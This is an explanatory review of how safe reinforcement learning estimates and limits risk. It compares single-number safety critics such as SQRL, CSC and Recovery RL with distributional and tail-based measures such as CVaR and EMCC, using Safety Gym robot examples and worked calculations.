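# Scalar and distributional risk estimates in safe reinforcement learning

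## How reinforcement learning measures and limits risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some measure of harm low. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous driving, healthcare and robotics as the obvious areas where this matters.

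To keep harm low, an agent needs an estimate of future harm. Most methods learn a single number, such as the average amount expected. Some researchers think this loses too much information, so they train agents to predict a whole probability distribution instead.

### A robot on a floor with hazards

The running example comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe a small robot that can turn and drive forwards or backwards on a flat floor. The floor has a goal and scattered hazards, which are circles the robot can drive straight through.

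At each time step the agent receives the state, here sensor readings such as the robot's speed and the direction and distance of nearby objects. It then picks an action, which sets how hard the robot turns and drives. The agent picks actions according to a rule called its policy, written π, which may involve chance. The simulator moves the robot and returns a reward, which is positive for progress towards the goal, and a cost, which is 1 if the robot is in a hazard and 0 otherwise. When the robot reaches the goal, a new goal appears elsewhere. After 1,000 steps the episode ends and the simulator draws a new layout. An episode's cost is the sum of the costs at each step, so it equals the number of steps the robot spent in hazards.

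Ray and colleagues set a budget d of 25 for a 1,000-step episode, or 2.5% of its length. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the suite in *Safety-Gymnasium*. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, still use the same episode length and budget for its navigation tasks.

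A robot that is one step away from a hazard has a cost of 0. The danger is all in what happens next, and estimating that is the job of a critic: a learned function, normally a neural network, that takes a state and an action and predicts what will follow. Agents commonly have a critic for reward. A safety critic predicts future cost or failure. If its output is expected cost, it should satisfy a Bellman equation, a rule that computes the value at one state from the values at the states that follow:

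$$Q_C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,c + \gamma\, Q_C(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here c is the cost of the coming step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less, and values below 1 give later costs less weight.

When the robot cuts a corner near a hazard, it has a 0.1 probability of skidding into the circle, which incurs a cost of 1 immediately and an expected 4 more before it gets out. With probability 0.9, it passes cleanly and incurs no further cost. With γ = 1, the expected cost of cutting the corner is 0.1 × (1 + 4) + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5. The agent is not given these probabilities, so it learns from the steps it records. For each step, the training procedure moves Q_C(s,a) a little towards the observed cost c plus the critic's own estimate for the next state. Over many steps, the estimate approaches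 the average, without anyone having to simulate whole episodes from every position on the floor.

Discounting puts the critic's output on a different scale from the budget, even though both are called "cost". Tetteh and Fleming use γ = 0.99 in one of their agents, so a hazard step 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. If a robot spread its 25 hazard steps evenly over an episode, the discounted total at the start would be about 2.5.

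### Setting a limit on expected cost

Ray and colleagues give two reasons to keep cost separate from reward instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward for each step in a hazard. First, no formula converts a safety requirement into the right size of penalty, so the designer has to guess. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to move through hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not ensure safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which less cost is not usefully safer. Unlike a penalty, a limit on cost expresses this directly.

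The standard way to write down such a limit is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Kushwaha and colleagues trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. A Markov decision process is the formal version of the robot's world: states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds the cost and the budget. The problem is then

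$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, and $J_C$ is its expected total cost. Many papers discount both sums. The formulation is still the default: *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the same problem.

The CMDP restricts only an average, but some constraints must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a maximum torque on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. They describe such constraints as hard to learn under, and say that engineers often enforce them with an external filter on the agent's actions.

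To solve the constrained problem, the usual approach turns it back into an unconstrained one by means of a Lagrange multiplier λ, an adjustable weight on cost:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

For any fixed λ the term λd is a constant, so the policy faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. That looks like the penalty that Ray and colleagues rejected, and it is one, except that the designer no longer picks its size. Training alternates between two moves. It improves the policy for the current λ, and then it changes λ. *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) gives the second move in its plainest form:

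$$\lambda \leftarrow \bigl[\lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr]_+$$

Here η is a small step size, the subscript + means that λ never drops below zero, and the algorithm takes $J_C$ from the costs of earlier episodes. Suppose λ is 0.5, η is 0.01, and recent episodes cost 60 on average. That average exceeds the budget of 25 by 35, so λ rises to 0.85, and every step in a hazard now subtracts 0.85 from the reward. If the average later falls to 15, λ drops by 0.1. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. The designer sets the budget in hazard steps, which a person can reason about, and training finds λ.

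This method has only partial theoretical support. Kushwaha and colleagues report that, for problems with finitely many states, the two-sided search finds the true constrained optimum under certain conditions. Tetteh and Fleming point out that when neural networks replace exact values, the method no longer guarantees even that the mean stays within budget.

The update to λ uses only one quantity, the mean cost of recent episodes minus the limit d. Two policies with the same mean cost therefore change λ by the same amount, however differently they spread that cost over episodes. An uneven spread can even earn more reward within the constraint. Suppose the direct route earns more reward than the detour and always costs 100, while the detour costs nothing. A policy that takes the direct route in one episode out of four has a mean cost of 25, so it satisfies a limit of 25 and earns more than always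 taking the detour.

### From the mean to the tail

Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the gap with a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, so a Lagrange multiplier would fall even though one episode in ten incurs four times the budget.

One response is to limit the probability of a bad episode. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that a bound on expected cost does not directly express whether each request stays within budget, and points to constraints on probability as the alternative. In the example, the chance of exceeding the budget is 10%. This probability ignores the size of the violations, so it would still be 10% if the ten bad episodes cost 1,000 each instead of 100.

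Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes in both. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, proposed it as the quantity to minimise when choosing a portfolio. The CVaR of a cost at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For an episode's cost C,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

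where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the quantile function: the lowest cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. Line up the 100 episodes from cheapest to most expensive. The quantile function is 0 up to u = 0.9 and 100 after that. With α = 0.1 the integral covers only the last stretch, which contributes 0.1 × 100 = 10, and dividing by 0.1 gives 100. In practice an evaluator runs 100 episodes and averages the ten most expensive.

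The integral is needed even to average the ten numbers in this example, because a simpler expression for CVaR gives the wrong answer. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives that expression, the expected cost given that it is at least the value at risk, with the condition that it applies to continuous distributions. Value at risk, an older measure in finance, is the cost at which the tail begins. Here it is 0, because 90% of episodes cost no more than 0. Every episode costs at least 0, so the simpler expression averages all of them and returns 10, the plain mean. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, treated CVaR for the general case, which includes distributions with jumps like this one. Such jumps are not unusual, since costs in Safety Gym are whole numbers.

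CVaR depends strongly on the choice of α. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) states that CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the maximum as α shrinks to 0. For the policy in the example, CVaR is 20 at α = 0.5, which is within the budget, exactly 25 at α = 0.4, and 100 at α = 0.1. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) instead uses α for the confidence level, so the worst 10% corresponds to α = 0.9. Here α = 0.1 always means the worst 10%.

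The same 2014 paper cites a second formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev, which turns CVaR into a minimisation. In the notation used here it reads

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-\nu)^+\bigr]\right\}$$

where $(C-\nu)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds ν, or 0 if it does not. The number ν is a trial value for where the tail begins. Setting ν = 0 in the example gives 0 + 10 × 10 = 100, the right answer again. The attraction is that once ν is fixed, what remains is an ordinary expectation, and expectations are what reinforcement learning already knows how to handle.

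Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when its CVaR at α = 0.1 is within the budget. The policy with ten episodes at 100 is not tail-safe. A tail-safe policy can still have episodes that go over the budget. If nine of the ten worst episodes have a cost of 5 and the tenth has a cost of 200, their average is 24.5, and the policy is tail-safe.

### Which number the dispute is about

A scalar is a single number, but in safe reinforcement learning the term can refer to any of three things, so people can easily end up arguing about different things.

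The cost signal, such as the robot's 0 or 1, is a scalar. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022) describes an environment that outputs a scalar cost at each step. The designer chooses whether that cost combines different harms. Safety Gym can report a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object, and Ray and colleagues combine them into one. A critic that predicts a distribution can learn from the same zeros and ones.

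The quantity that an evaluator finally compares with a threshold is also a scalar, such as mean cost or CVaR. It more or less has to be, because a verdict of safe or unsafe against a budget of 25 requires reducing the episodes to a single number.

Methods differ mainly in the critic's estimate, which comes between the cost signal and the final test. A scalar critic gives one number for each state and action, such as expected cost or probability of failure. A distributional critic predicts the probability distribution of the cost still to come. Tetteh and Fleming's experiments show that the critic and the test can vary separately. One group of their agents keeps a scalar cost critic and adjusts the multiplier λ by a measure of the tail of recent episodes. Another group has a critic that predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action, then averages the highest of them into a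 single penalty. Both groups then face the same test, on the undiscounted costs of complete episodes. The multiplier applies the same weight everywhere on the floor, while the distributional critic's estimate can identify a turn at a particular corner as risky before the agent makes it.

A distribution can also describe two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment or the policy, such as whether a robot skids at a corner. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, as when the robot meets an arrangement of hazards unlike any it has trained on. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but does not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

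The literature takes three positions on how to represent risk. The first is that one number per state and action is enough to guide the agent, provided that the number is well chosen and well learned. The second is that the agent should learn the distribution of future cost, so that it can act on the tail as well as the mean. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) takes the third position. It also finds a scalar insufficiently expressive, but its agent learns a distribution over time: the probability that the next unsafe state is one step away, two steps away, and so on up to a fixed horizon.

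## The case for a single risk estimate

The case for a single risk estimate is strongest when failure ends the episode, as when a walking robot falls over or a robot hand drops the object it was turning. Nothing worse can follow in that episode, so the probability that an action leads to failure is enough to describe its risk.

### When the mean fixes the whole distribution

Suppose that the environment charges a cost of 1 for a failure and nothing otherwise, and that a failure ends the episode. Without discounting, the total cost C can then only be 0 or 1. Write p for the probability that it is 1. Such a quantity is a Bernoulli variable, and its mean is p:

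$$\mathbb{E}[C] = 1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1-p) = p$$

A critic that has learned the expected cost has therefore learned p, and p settles everything else about the distribution. The variance is p(1 − p). The quantile function is 0 up to u = 1 − p and 1 after that. CVaR averages this function over the last stretch, of length α. If p is smaller than α, the stretch contains ones over a length p and zeros over the rest, so the average is p/α. If p is α or more, the stretch contains only ones. Hence

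$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\left(1, \frac{p}{\alpha}\right)$$

At α = 0.1, a policy that fails in 2% of episodes has a CVaR of 0.2, and one that fails in 5% has a CVaR of 0.5. Requiring CVaR to be below 0.3 therefore accepts exactly the same policies as requiring the failure probability p to be below 0.03. CVaR carries less information than p here, since it is 1 both for a policy that fails in 10% of episodes and for one that always fails.

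The same reasoning applies to every state and action along the way, because the critic's output is the probability of failure from that point on. A distributional critic adds no information. If it predicted 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the correct values would all be zeros and ones, and the position of the jump from zero to one would give this probability only to within about 3 percentage points.

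*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) states the two premises that make expected cost the probability of a violation, which are that violations end the episode and that the discount factor γ is 1. The argument for a single estimate weakens if either premise fails. If the episode continues after a violation, costs can accumulate, as they do for the robot in Safety Gym's hazards, and the mean no longer determines the distribution. If γ is below 1, the critic's output depends on both how likely a violation is and how soon it will occur.

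### SQRL: learning a failure probability and filtering actions with it

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, built an agent around this kind of estimate. They call the method Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning, or SQRL. It starts from a failure indicator I(s), which is 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. Their reason for asking so little of the designer is that a fall or a dropped object is easy to recognise, while the conditions that lead up to it are hard to write down in advance. The critic learns those conditions through a Bellman equation:

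$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

The value is 1 in a failure state, where the calculation stops. In any other state, it is the average value at the next step multiplied by the discount factor. Suppose an action has a 0.2 probability of causing an immediate fall and otherwise leads to a state where the critic's value is 0.05. With no discount, the action's value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.

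SQRL discounts future failures heavily, using a discount factor of 0.65 in one task and 0.7 in the others, to limit how far back in time the failure signal spreads. At 0.7, a failure certain to happen in seven steps has a value of only about 0.08, below the threshold of 0.1 that Srinivasan and colleagues normally used. So SQRL's critic gives only a short-range warning, and the Bernoulli argument applies to it only approximately.

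SQRL uses the critic to mask the policy, setting the probability of every action whose critic value exceeds the threshold ε to zero and rescaling the rest. In practice, the agent draws several candidate actions, discards those above ε and picks from the remainder in proportion to their probabilities under the policy. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest critic value. These fallback actions typically steadied the robot and limited the reward it could collect in the rest of the episode.

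Training has two phases. Pre-training takes place where failures are tolerable, such as in simulation or on a slow-moving robot with a person nearby. The agent learns an easier version of its task together with the critic, and it favours actions just under the threshold because these are the most informative about where the boundary lies. In fine-tuning, the agent learns the target task, starting from the pre-trained policy and using the critic as a mask. A Lagrange multiplier pushes the policy towards actions that the mask allows.

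Pre-training can bias the critic's estimates. A failure probability depends on what the agent does next, so the estimates depend on the policy that produced the training data. Many reinforcement learning algorithms reuse stored experience, and the oldest experience comes from a policy that acts almost at random. For example, the robot might sensibly slow down before a narrow bridge, and the random policy might then steer it over the edge. A critic trained on many such episodes will rate slowing down as dangerous, although a competent agent would have crossed safely afterwards, and the mask will then block a good action.

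Srinivasan and colleagues deal with this by training the critic on recent episodes that the agent collected with the mask on, so that careful behaviour follows a careful action. Their implementation is only a partial fix, because they draw the next action from the unmasked policy when they compute the critic's training targets. They do this because the early critic is so pessimistic that it would reject most safe actions.

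They also prove that every policy met during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure within ε. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that pre-training covered every state and action that comes up later, and that a safe action always exists. It also assumes that any action that can cause a failure at the next step does so with a probability above ε. With an exact critic, the result follows almost directly, since every permitted action has a value below ε and so does their average. The difficulty is in getting an exact critic. The paper makes these assumptions only for the analysis, not for its experiments.

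Those experiments used three simulated tasks. In "drunk spider", an agent with noisy movements must reach a goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or a longer way round. The Minitaur, a four-legged robot, was pre-trained to run at 0.3 metres per second, then had to run at 0.4 or cope with 25% higher foot friction. A five-fingered hand that had practised quarter turns of a cube had to turn it an eighth of a turn further. During fine-tuning, SQRL's failure rate was 1% on drunk spider and around 5% on the Minitaur speed task, where the robot fell about three times as often with the same learning algorithm but no safety critic. On the cube task, SQRL had the fewest drops, but the agent without a safety critic performed the rotation better.

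The baselines included constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm for the constrained problem, an agent with an ensemble of ten critics, and Worst Cases Policy Gradients, which learns a distribution and optimises the predicted worst case. SQRL had fewer failures than this distributional agent. The result slightly favours scalar estimates, but the agent's distribution described task performance, so the experiment did not compare a scalar safety critic with a distributional one.

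### CSC: erring on the high side

A learned critic will be wrong somewhere, and an estimate that is too low does more harm than one that is too high. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Like SQRL, their method, CSC, needs only a binary failure signal from the environment. The critic minimises

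$$w\left(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q_C(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_C(s,a) - \text{target}\right)^2\right]$$

The usual squared term pulls the estimate towards the value that the Bellman equation gives. The term weighted by w lowers the estimate for actions in the stored data and raises it for actions that the current policy prefers. These effects cancel where the policy repeats what is in the data, but only the increase applies to new actions, so CSC treats unfamiliar actions as risky without a separate measure of uncertainty. The technique comes from conservative Q-learning, which lowers estimates of reward for similar reasons. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for w and found almost the same performance. This is convenient for users, but such a small effect from a hundredfold change makes it hard to tell how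 much of CSC's success is due to the overestimate.

When CSC acts, it draws an action from the policy and checks whether the critic's value is at most ε. If not, it draws again. Here the threshold moves during training:

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)(d - F)$$

The budget d is the largest acceptable probability of failure per episode, and F is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, d = 0.03 and F = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If F exceeds d, the threshold is negative and no probability can meet it. In practice, the agent stops after 100 draws and takes the action with the lowest value, even if that value is above the threshold.

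The overestimate also enters a guarantee. With high probability, the failure probability of the policy after each update satisfies

$$P(\text{failure}) \le d + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In this bound, ζ is the sampling error in the observed failure rate, Δ is the average overestimate in the critic's comparison of actions, and δ limits how far one update may change the policy. A_max is the largest difference in average risk between the new and old policies' actions at any one state. The bound is tighter when the overestimate is larger and looser when the policy changes more.

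The bound is very loose with the paper's own settings. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the worst case, A_max = 2, to calculate how large Δ must be to keep the failure probability within d. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, their formula requires Δ to exceed about 28, but Δ cannot exceed 2 because the critic's output is capped at 1. The guarantee is therefore meaningful only if an update changes the risk very little at every state. A further theorem, which builds on the same bound, states that total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of training steps, provided that the budget shrinks on a suitable schedule.

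In the five simulated tasks, a point-shaped robot and a car each had to cross a field of traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it and, in a separate task, without leaving a marked area, and a four-legged Laikago robot had to walk without falling. The baselines were an unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure, CPO, and an agent with an ensemble of 20 safety critics. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report that CSC failed far less often during training than the baselines and earned comparable or higher task reward. CPO and the ensemble also eventually brought failures close to zero, but CSC did so much earlier.

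According to the paper's introduction, CSC had up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than prior safe exploration methods. The results are learning curves averaged over four random seeds, so it is hard to tell which task and baseline the 50% refers to. CSC failed quite often at the start, even with a budget of zero, because the critic had not yet learned anything useful. After about 500 episodes, the failure rate was below the budget.

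The two trap tasks also show how the Bernoulli argument can apply beyond falls and breakages. The robot starts with a health counter of 25 and loses one point for each step in a trap. At zero it dies, and the episode ends. This resembles the Safety Gym problem with its budget of 25 hazard steps, but the designers have turned a cumulative cost into a single failure, running out of budget. If the agent can see the counter, the probability of that failure is again a single number that determines the distribution. No episode can go far over the budget, because the environment stops it. This conversion is possible whenever the robot can actually be stopped at the limit, but it ignores all differences below the limit, so a run with 24 steps in traps counts the same as a run with none.

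### Recovery RL: the same number put to different uses

Thananjeyan and colleagues train much the same critic as SQRL but give the agent two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. When it proposes an action whose estimated failure probability is above the threshold, a recovery policy trained only to lower that probability takes over. The task policy then trains on the outcome as if its own proposal had led to it, so it learns to expect little reward from such proposals. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

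The Recovery RL paper tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a da Vinci surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles seen through a camera. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the robot, with three runs per algorithm.

Four of the five earlier methods in the comparison, including SQRL, used the same pre-trained safety critic as Recovery RL but did different things with its output, for instance adding it to the training objective or using it to filter actions. Given such large differences between agents with the same kind of critic, an unsafe agent with a scalar critic is weak evidence against scalar estimates, since the fault may lie in how the agent uses the estimate.

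Thananjeyan and colleagues also examined Recovery RL's constraint violations. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when they occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to get the robot out of it. This suggests that recognising risk was often not the main problem, although the warning may have come too late to help.

### The worst violation ahead

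A scalar estimate need not be a probability or an expected sum. In control theory, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis assigns each state the worst violation along the path that follows. Let h(s) measure how badly a state breaks the constraint, for example how many centimetres the robot is inside a hazard, with 0 for no violation. For a fixed policy in a world without chance, the value is

$$V_h(s) = \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}$$

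If a robot's path takes it 2, 5 and then 3 centimetres into three hazards, its value at the start is 5, the greatest of these depths. A value of 0 means that the robot will never enter a hazard. This measure suits a constraint that must hold at every step better than a limit on average cost does.

The traditional way to compute such values is to solve a partial differential equation on a grid of states. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and that in practice engineers have used this method on systems with at most six. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, used reinforcement learning to get past this limit. According to the 2024 survey, they obtained results on a system with 18 state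 variables without a model of its dynamics.

The worst violation also has weaknesses, which *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes. If the robot in the example learns to avoid the first and third hazards, its value at the start is still 5, so the value doesn't reflect the improvement. An agent can also commit any number of smaller violations without changing the value. Finally, the definition assumes a single future path, but many are possible when chance affects what happens.

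Their own method, RESPO, replaces the worst violation with φ(s), the probability that the path from s ever reaches a violation. Its Bellman equation is SQRL's without the discount. It sets φ to 1 in a violating state and otherwise to the average of φ over the next states. In training, RESPO applies a discount slightly below 1 to make learning converge. Whether the path ever reaches a violation is a yes-or-no event, even if the episode continues afterward, so φ determines the distribution of that event but not the distribution of the total cost.

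RESPO uses φ to decide which of two goals matters more. Where even the safest policy would probably violate the constraint, training concentrates on reducing expected cost. Elsewhere, it maximises reward subject to zero expected cost. On PointButton, a Safety Gym task with moving obstacles, an earlier method based on the worst violation got slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times the violations. Ganai and colleagues also tested the parts separately. Using expected cost alone, with a limit of zero, kept violations low but brought reward close to zero. When they kept φ but replaced expected cost with the worst violation, costs were very high. RESPO's good results thus depend on two scalars per state, so they do not fully support a strict case for a single estimate.

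Researchers continue to study scalar safety values. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value through a running cost and proves that the value's sign identifies the states from which a system can reach a given set. It also proves that the values from reinforcement learning converge to the solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation as the time step shrinks. The contribution is mainly theoretical, since the test is a comparison with a numerical solution on one classical benchmark. Tetteh and Fleming's 2026 experimental comparison includes agents with a scalar cost critic.

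### Practical reasons to keep the estimate simple

Even when the Bernoulli premises fail, a scalar is easier to work with than a distribution. The critic learns a single number by reducing a squared error, as an ordinary reward critic does. The designer does not have to choose how many quantiles to predict or which part of a distribution to act on.

A probability also gives the designer one threshold with a plain meaning. Srinivasan and colleagues tried two thresholds on the drunk spider task with strong noise in the agent's movements. At ε = 0.05 the agent took the long way round the lava, and at ε = 0.2 it went straight between the pits, consistently over several trials. They still had to tune the threshold and the discount for each task, and they recommend doing so during pre-training because it would be unsafe later. With a heavy discount, the threshold is no longer a true probability,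 so setting it to 0.1 does not limit failures to 10% of episodes.

A safety critic can also carry over from one task to another. The definition of a fall does not depend on the robot's target speed, so a critic trained at one speed can help at another. A critic can learn from old data too. Recovery RL still did well on one simulated task after Thananjeyan and colleagues cut the critic's initial data from 20,000 recorded steps to 1,000. CSC's failures during training fell markedly when Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave it 1,000 steps labelled safe or unsafe at the start of the car task.

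Transfer is the weakest of these arguments for using a scalar rather than a distribution. The distribution of future cost depends on the reward function no more than its mean does, so it could transfer to a new task in the same way. Both also depend on the policy. For example, a robot that runs faster will fall with a different probability from the same state.

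## What a single risk estimate cannot distinguish

When costs can accumulate, or the discount factor is below 1, many different futures correspond to the same risk estimate. Mani and colleagues object to the critics used in SQRL and CSC for this reason. They argue that a simple scalar cannot represent the risk of exploring from a state, uncertainty in how the environment will respond, or uncertainty about which actions the policy will choose next.

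Every average discards detail, most of which is irrelevant to the decision. The loss matters only when two futures have the same risk estimate but the stated objective calls for different actions in them. If the designer only wants to keep the mean cost within the budget, an exact critic of expected cost discards nothing relevant, however unevenly the costs are distributed.

The usual formula shows where the detail goes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the cost critic's target as

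$$V_C^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\,\right]$$

Here c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs of successive steps from state s under policy π. The average 𝔼 hides how cost varies between episodes. The powers of γ mix how likely a cost is with how soon it comes. The sum ignores whether costs come together or apart, and the π means that the number holds for one way of behaving only. Each of these can produce a pair of futures that the critic scores alike. (Two equal estimates can also rest on very unequal amounts of data, which is a separate problem.)

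### A sure cost and a rare large one

Suppose the robot has two routes past a group of hazards. One always has a cost of 10. The other follows Tetteh and Fleming's example, with a 10% chance of a cost of 100. Both have an expected cost of 10. Policy updates often use the cost advantage, which is an action's expected cost minus the average for that state. Here the advantage is 0 for both routes, so the agent will take whichever earns more reward.

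With a budget of 25 and the CVaR test at α = 0.1, that can be a mistake, because only the sure cost is tail-safe. Its CVaR is 10, while the gamble's is 100. Several papers from 2026 base their arguments on this kind of pair. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) argues that averaging cost over episodes masks rare catastrophic failures, and *BCPPO* (2026) argues that controlling the mean can miss them. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution of safe costs, and switching the agent to recovery behaviour when the tail departs from that reference.

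*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* also includes a proof that a Lagrange multiplier driven by CVaR gets a stronger signal of violation than one driven by the mean. For the gamble, with a step size of 0.01, the mean lowers the multiplier by 0.15 and CVaR raises it by 0.75. The direction of this result is expected because the average of the worst episodes is never below the average of all of them.

The gamble is better than the sure cost under some objectives. If a single step in a hazard ruins the robot, the sure route destroys it in every episode, while the gamble destroys it in only one out of ten. A designer who wants few ruined robots should choose the gamble, even though CVaR rates it as far worse. Expected cost does not help with the choice under either objective. A cost distribution can be used to calculate both CVaR and the probability of ruin, but someone still has to decide which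 to use.

### Near dangers and distant ones

A failure critic with a discount of 0.95 gives a value of about 0.358 to a failure that is certain to happen in 20 steps (0.95²⁰). It gives the same value to a 37.7% chance of failure on the next step with no danger after that (0.95 × 0.377).

A filter with a fixed threshold treats these two situations the same, but they need different handling. The robot with 20 steps left can still brake, turn around or wait for a person to step in, but it will fail every time if it carries on as it is. The other robot has to act immediately or not at all, and it will get through unharmed in 62.3% of cases even if it changes nothing.

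Setting γ to 1 separates them, because the values become 1 and 0.377. But then a failure that is certain to happen in 20 steps gets the same value as one that is certain to happen on the next step. An undiscounted cost distribution has the same problem, because the total cost is 1 in both cases. Mani and colleagues' steps-to-cost distribution addresses it.

Discounting also biases the estimate downward. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the true probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state with estimates from a Bellman equation with a fixed discount. A compensation factor made the estimates much less conservative, which means the discount had made success look less likely than it was. The same effect is dangerous when estimating the probability of failure, because an estimate that is too low makes the robot look safer than it is.

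### Ten steps in a row or ten apart

Suppose one robot clips the edge of a hazard ten times in an episode, for one step each time, and another drives into a hazard and stays there for ten steps. If each step in a hazard has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, both episodes have a total cost of 10. If each robot does this in every episode, their total costs have the same distribution, and therefore the same mean and the same CVaR at every α. A distributional critic is no better than a scalar one at distinguishing these robots, because summing the costs removes the difference between them.

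Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a metric for this, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode τ, take the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode. A batch D of episodes that the agent collects between updates gets the score of its worst episode:

$$\text{MCC}(D) = \max_{\tau \in D}\frac{\text{longest run in } \tau}{\text{length of } \tau}, \qquad \text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\text{MCC}(D)\right]$$

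In a 50-step episode, ten scattered steps score 0.02, while ten consecutive steps score 0.2. Eckel and colleagues compute the metric separately for each third of training and average only the worst 10% of batch scores, as in CVaR.

They care about runs because they think a long violation does more harm than a few short ones, and that brief contact with the edge of a hazard teaches the agent more about where the boundary is. The claim about harm depends on the application. It fits a motor that overheats if it runs too hard for too long, but not a robot among people, where ten separate collisions may well be worse than one long contact.

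The paper that introduced Circle2D, a small environment, tested five algorithms on it. The reward rises towards the centre of a circle, but every step in most of the circle costs 1. Episodes last 50 steps and the cost budget is 5. To do well, the agent has to go round to the far side, where a cost-free corridor leads inwards. On the hardest of the four levels, CPO and WCSAC, which limits CVaR instead of expected cost, both had a cost rate of 0.11 per step over training. In the last third of training, however, EMCC, the expected longest run of consecutive cost steps as a fraction of the episode, was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, or about 10 and 25 steps. The cost rate did not show this difference, and limiting the tail of the total cost did not prevent WCSAC's long runs.

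The way the metric works probably doesn't explain the gap. CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC collected one, so each CPO score was the worst of ten episodes, which should have raised it. However, the results average only three random seeds.

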